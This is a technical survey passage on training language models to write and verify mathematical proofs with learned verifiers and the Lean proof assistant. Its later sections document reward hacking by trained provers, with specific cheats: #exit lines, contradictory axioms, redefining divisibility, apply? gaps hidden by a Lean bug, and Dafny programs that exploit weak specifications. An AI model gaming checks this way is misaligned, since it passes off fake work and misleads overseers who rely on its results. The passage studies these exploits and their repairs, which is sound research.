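Mathematical experts first scored sample proofs of competition problems as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier then learned by GRPO to list a proof's faults and score the proof, with a larger reward the closer its score was to the experts'.

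This left a loophole. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults, and still earn full reward. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

format × closeness to the expert score × quality of the analysis.

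An invented fault now lowers the reward even when the score is right. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also supplied the training signal, so the improvement may partly reflect training toward what it rates highly.

The verifier's score next served as the reward for a proof generator. The generator had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward, provided the format was correct, was

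0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The second part depends on how accurately the generator scores its own proof and on the meta-verifier's grade. A flawed proof that deserves 0 receives no reward if the generator scores it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator identifies the real faults. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the generator always gets more reward for that than for accurately assessing a flawed proof.

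As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples. For each new proof, the team collected many analyses and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, then retrained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

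This removes human judgment from the labeling when the proofs are hardest. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figures. Repeated checks catch a verifier's occasional oversights but not the mistakes it makes every time, as Kong and colleagues showed in an experiment with eight runs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance measured by independent standards stagnates or declines.

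Independent grading suggests that this had not happened to a ruinous extent. Using heavy computation, with up to 16 rounds of refining a pool of proofs, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Because experts marked these proofs, the results are much better evidence than the paper's comparisons with other models on 91 in-house problems, which its own verifier graded.

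DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best counterexample to the claim that training against a learned judge must end badly. However, the paper doesn't track expert scores alongside the verifier's during training, so it can't rule out that the policy learned exploits. It also doesn't answer the objection about cost, since the method needed expert labels, a meta-verifier and repeated retraining. The verifier has to find the faulty steps in a proof to justify its score, but it gives each proof only one score, so the generator's reward doesn't assign credit or blame to individual steps.

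## Formal proof checkers as a source of step rewards

DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on a learned verifier that gave each proof a single score. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, instead applies rules that stay the same however the policy changes, and it can report which part of a proof failed. Most recent work on training language models to write formal proofs uses the proof assistant Lean.

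### A small proof in Lean

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, give an example about moving the line y = 5 − 3x down by 3 units. Slightly shortened, and with the terms reordered, it reads:

```
theorem line_down (y : ℝ → ℝ) (h : y = fun x => 5 - 3 * x) :
    ∀ x, y x - 3 = 2 - 3 * x := by
  intro x
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The hypothesis h gives the formula for y, and the goal is to show that y(x) − 3 = 2 − 3x for every x. The last three lines are tactics, which are commands that transform the goal.

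| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | for every x, y(x) − 3 = 2 − 3x |
| `intro x` | takes an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = 2 − 3x |
| `rw [h]` | replaces y by its formula | (5 − 3x) − 3 = 2 − 3x |
| `ring` | does the algebra | none left |

Some tactics replace a goal with several subgoals. For example, if the goal is to prove that x is at least −1/2 and less than 45/8, the tactic `constructor` creates one subgoal for each bound, and the proof is finished only when both are proved.

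Lean's tactics together build a fully explicit proof, which a separate program called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel decides whether the proof is correct because tactics can be complicated programs with bugs.

Lean supplies much of what ordinary prose lacks. Its parser finds where each tactic begins and ends. A temporary assumption, such as the guess that A is a knight, appears in the list of hypotheses and applies only within its own branch of the proof. A jump to the answer fails unless some tactic can construct the missing argument. Ali and colleagues used a solver to get similar verdicts on logic puzzles, but Lean can express most of mathematics.

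Steps in Lean still vary in size. The `ring` tactic can replace a page of algebra. Lean's record of the proof above has four entries because it lists the formula inside `rw [h]` separately.

A tactic that produces no error can also leave goals that are impossible to prove. The absence of an error means only that the old goal would follow from the new ones. For example, if the goal is 2 ≤ 3 and a tactic applies the lemma that a ≤ b whenever a = b, the step is sound, but the new goal is 2 = 3, which cannot be proved.

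### Turning errors into rewards

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these verdicts to train models without a learned judge. Each tactic receives a reward of

- 1 if the whole proof passes;
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error;
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

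The software subtracts the fraction of the group's proofs that passed from the tactic's reward and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, so choosing it determines what kind of step the model takes. Spreading the reward over all the tactic's tokens, or moving it to the last one, gave lower scores.

Suppose one proof in a group of four passes and another fails at its third tactic. Every token of the failed proof has an ordinary advantage of −0.58. The first token of each sound tactic gets a further −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, for a total of −0.88, while the first token of each later tactic totals −0.93. Training therefore discourages the sound tactics almost as strongly as the others. The distinction matters more when all four proofs fail, because ordinary GRPO then produces no update, whereas here the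 sound tactics get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1.

The rule about the first error is needed because Lean often continues after an error. If the tactic meant to prove a false claim fails, Lean reports the error but may still let later tactics use the claim. Those tactics can then look correct even though they depend on a false claim. Kim and Yun add that a language model writes each tactic as a continuation of the text before it, so everything after the error continues an invalid argument.

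The rule can penalize correct steps in proofs that branch. An error in proving the lower bound on x doesn't affect the upper bound, but a correct proof of the upper bound would still receive −0.1 per tactic if it came second. Even so, dropping the rule lowered accuracy by about a point.

The table shows results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs without a chain of thought. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts passes.

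| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Reward for whole proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Tactic rewards added 1.3 points to ordinary GRPO's score on MiniF2F, or about three of the benchmark's 244 problems, and nothing on ProofNet. But with 32 attempts, the ProofNet score rose from 17.2% to 18.6%. A second model gained 0.6 points on MiniF2F and 0.8 on ProofNet at 64 attempts, and ordinary GRPO accounted for 0.2 points of the MiniF2F gain.

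If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check a proof, the reward scheme gives every tactic in it zero, which is more than a sound tactic earns in an ordinary failed proof. A policy could in principle gain by writing proofs that are slow to check. There is no sign that this happened, since the average proof length stayed stable. Kim and Yun relate their rewards to the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues but do not claim that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

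### Sound steps that lead nowhere

One failed proof from Kim and Yun suggests why a perfect checker of validity didn't help more. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot reason about an unknown function. Only `omega` produced an error. The nine substitutions were valid, so each received −0.05, the same reward a decisive step would have received in a failed proof.

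Judging whether a step helps requires a measure of progress, and Ji and colleagues tried three. They trained Kimina-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a plain reward for success or failure, and added a bonus based on each measure in turn. The scores are for MiniF2F with 32 attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With a bonus based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |
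| With a bonus for powerful tactics such as `ring` | 68.0% |
| With a bonus for closing goals | 67.2% |

The differences are one to three problems. The one improvement is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes short proofs as better, but its formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour long ones.

The bonus for closing goals gives all the credit to the tactic that closes a goal, even when earlier tactics made that possible. If a tactic starts with g goals and leaves g′, it scores 1 − g′/g, or zero if that is negative. In the proof about the line, `intro x` and `rw [h]` each leave one goal and score 0, while `ring` scores 1, although it would have failed without the substitution before it. `constructor` also scores 0 because it turns one goal into two, even when the proof needs the split.

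These experiments only partly tested step rewards. Ji and colleagues gave the bonuses to successful proofs alone and added them to the score of the whole proof, so the bonuses couldn't show which part of a failed attempt was worth keeping.

Lean's information about errors helped more when the model could read it. Ji and colleagues' model writes a proof, receives Lean's error message and tries once more. Its first tries solved 64.7% of MiniF2F, slightly less than the 65.5% that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved, and the corrections raised this to 68.4%. The corrections are extra attempts, so the comparison is not quite fair. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, makes a better-controlled comparison with a budget of 32 calls to Lean. Access to Lean's feedback raised the share of MiniF2F problems that its 560-billion-parameter model solved from 84.4%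 to 90.2%.

The same model does even better when it first writes a sketch, a proof that relies on several unproved lemmas. One sketch is for a Putnam problem, which is to prove that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 divides the sum of the divisors of n. Its lemmas state that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and 7 when divided by 8, and that the sum is therefore divisible by both 3 and 8. Sketching raised the model's score on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems, from 10.4% to 28.9%.

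A lemma is a more promising unit for rewards than a tactic, because Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone proves them. This gives some evidence that the lemmas are relevant, which a validity check cannot give. It doesn't establish progress, since a lemma may be false or may restate the theorem. The LongCat team warns the model in its instructions against lemmas that only rearrange the target, and the team's search stops a chain of them after five.

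### Hacking around the checker

Lean's kernel is about as reliable as a verifier can be, but a training reward also depends on the software that sends proofs to Lean and interprets the response. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning, the LongCat team saw the pass rate on training problems surge because the model had learned to cheat. The software checked only that Lean reported no errors and that the text of the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could cheat by editing other parts of the file.

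The team identified nine kinds of cheating and illustrated them on a problem from the 2025 Putnam. In that problem, S is a non-empty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The question is whether S must contain every positive integer. One trick leaves the theorem untouched but redefines "divides" earlier in the file so that every number divides every other, which makes the claim trivial. Another adds a contradiction as an axiom, from which anything can be proved. A third writes `#exit` above the theorem, so that Lean stops processing the file before it reaches the theorem and reports no errors.

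The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file, and resumed training with it from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Trained with the old checks (step 100) | Trained with the stricter check (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean reports no errors | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem's text is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
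| The rest of the file is also legitimate | 27.9% | 48.7% |

If the stricter check is right, 713 of the 999 proofs that the old checks accepted from the first model were fake. The model also produced far fewer real proofs than the second one, so cheating seems to have replaced real proofs. Moya and colleagues produced the same pattern in a small model, but they had deliberately taught that model its exploit. The tricks also work on almost any theorem, and Li and colleagues found that training amplifies this kind of shared error.

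Cheating continued after the repair, perhaps because training had resumed from a point where the model had already begun learning to cheat. The stricter check rejected 203 of the 702 proofs from the second model that passed the old checks.

An earlier case went unnoticed at first. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported a surprising result. Without writing out its reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The smaller model solved 23 problems in this mode and 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning helped it on ProofNet.

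Some of these solutions were not proofs. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that two published Putnam solutions contain `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for useful lemmas while a person is writing a proof. If left in a finished proof, it has the same effect as `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing argument. Lean normally warns about such gaps, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces the missing warning to a bug in versions before 4.20.0 and identifies at least three affected proofs, one of them from MiniF2F. *LeanTree* suggests that only the small model learned to exploit the bug.

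Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the extent of the problem. Each time a proof compiled, they had Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on. A proof with a hidden gap depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`, even if Lean prints no warning. The table shows how many of 659 PutnamBench problems the small DeepSeek model solved with independent attempts and with a tree search that favoured plans whose proofs compiled.

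| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the real gain was one. Tree search found more proofs, both real and fake, and the fake share stayed around 40%. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the fake proofs to the search, which left the model's parameters unchanged. The DeepSeek model already had a tendency to produce them, while two other provers produced none in the same audit. It probably acquired this tendency in its own training, though the audit did not examine that training.

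None of these exploits required the kernel to accept an invalid derivation.

| Exploit | What the kernel did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| `#exit` above the theorem | never received the theorem | the software treated a lack of errors as a proof |
| A contradictory axiom | correctly derived the theorem from it | the software did not check the axioms |
| A new meaning for "divides" | correctly proved a different theorem | the software compared only the theorem's text |
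| `apply?` | did not certify a complete proof | Lean's front end gave no warning, and the software relied on warnings |

The faults need different repairs. Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes the contradictory axiom and the gap that `apply?` leaves, but it would not reveal a new definition of divisibility, because the altered theorem has a genuine proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms and applying the strictest available verification during training. It also describes comparator, a tool that accepts only a conservative set of axioms and rejects the tactic `native_decide`, which makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Kim and Yun trained with a version of Lean from before the patch, so their models' proofs are worth auditing, although they started from different models.

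### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even with flawless software, Lean checks only the statement it is given. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a small slip can change its meaning. In the fraction problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and the answer is 14. Because the numerator is a whole number, a translator might declare x as a natural number. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, which makes 2/5 equal to 0. If the task is to produce an x that satisfies the equation, Lean will accept x = 4, because 4/5 also rounds down to 0, and a wrong answer will be rewarded. If the task is to prove that x must be 14, no proof exists, even though 14 is the right answer to the original problem.

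*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets a written specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training, but the model also learned to exploit faulty specifications. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0, and the checker correctly approved it. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

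Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks, so the share of the gain that came from weak specifications is unknown. He then had a language model rate the specifications of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection, and kept 1,149 after excluding the unfaithful and trivial ones. In a new run on these tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filtered tasks were also harder in other ways, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was spurious.

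This filter brings back a learned judge. The LongCat team also relies on learned judges, and has two language models vote on whether a Lean statement faithfully represents the original problem. By this measure, the team's model correctly translated at least 97% of the problems on each of seven benchmarks, given eight attempts and access to tools. But one of the tools was the faithfulness check itself, so the model could revise a translation until it passed. The scores show that the model can pass the check, but people would have to read the translations to find out how many are right. Translation was also one of the tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, which puts the judges under the same optimization pressure as any other learned reward.

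Published benchmarks contain translation errors as well. The LongCat team found official Lean statements that did not match the original problems and replaced them with versions written by its own model before testing. High scores on formal benchmarks therefore depend partly on who checked the statements.

Machine-checked proof is now used well beyond benchmarks. Tan reports that Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, has produced Lean proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had gone unsolved for decades. For a result of that kind, mathematicians can examine the formal statement and its definitions closely, even if nobody reads the proof. This can take considerable work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, experts formalizing a theorem by Peter Scholze spent a month translating the statement of one key intermediate result. Reinforcement learning uses thousands of statements,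 too many for people to examine each one that closely.
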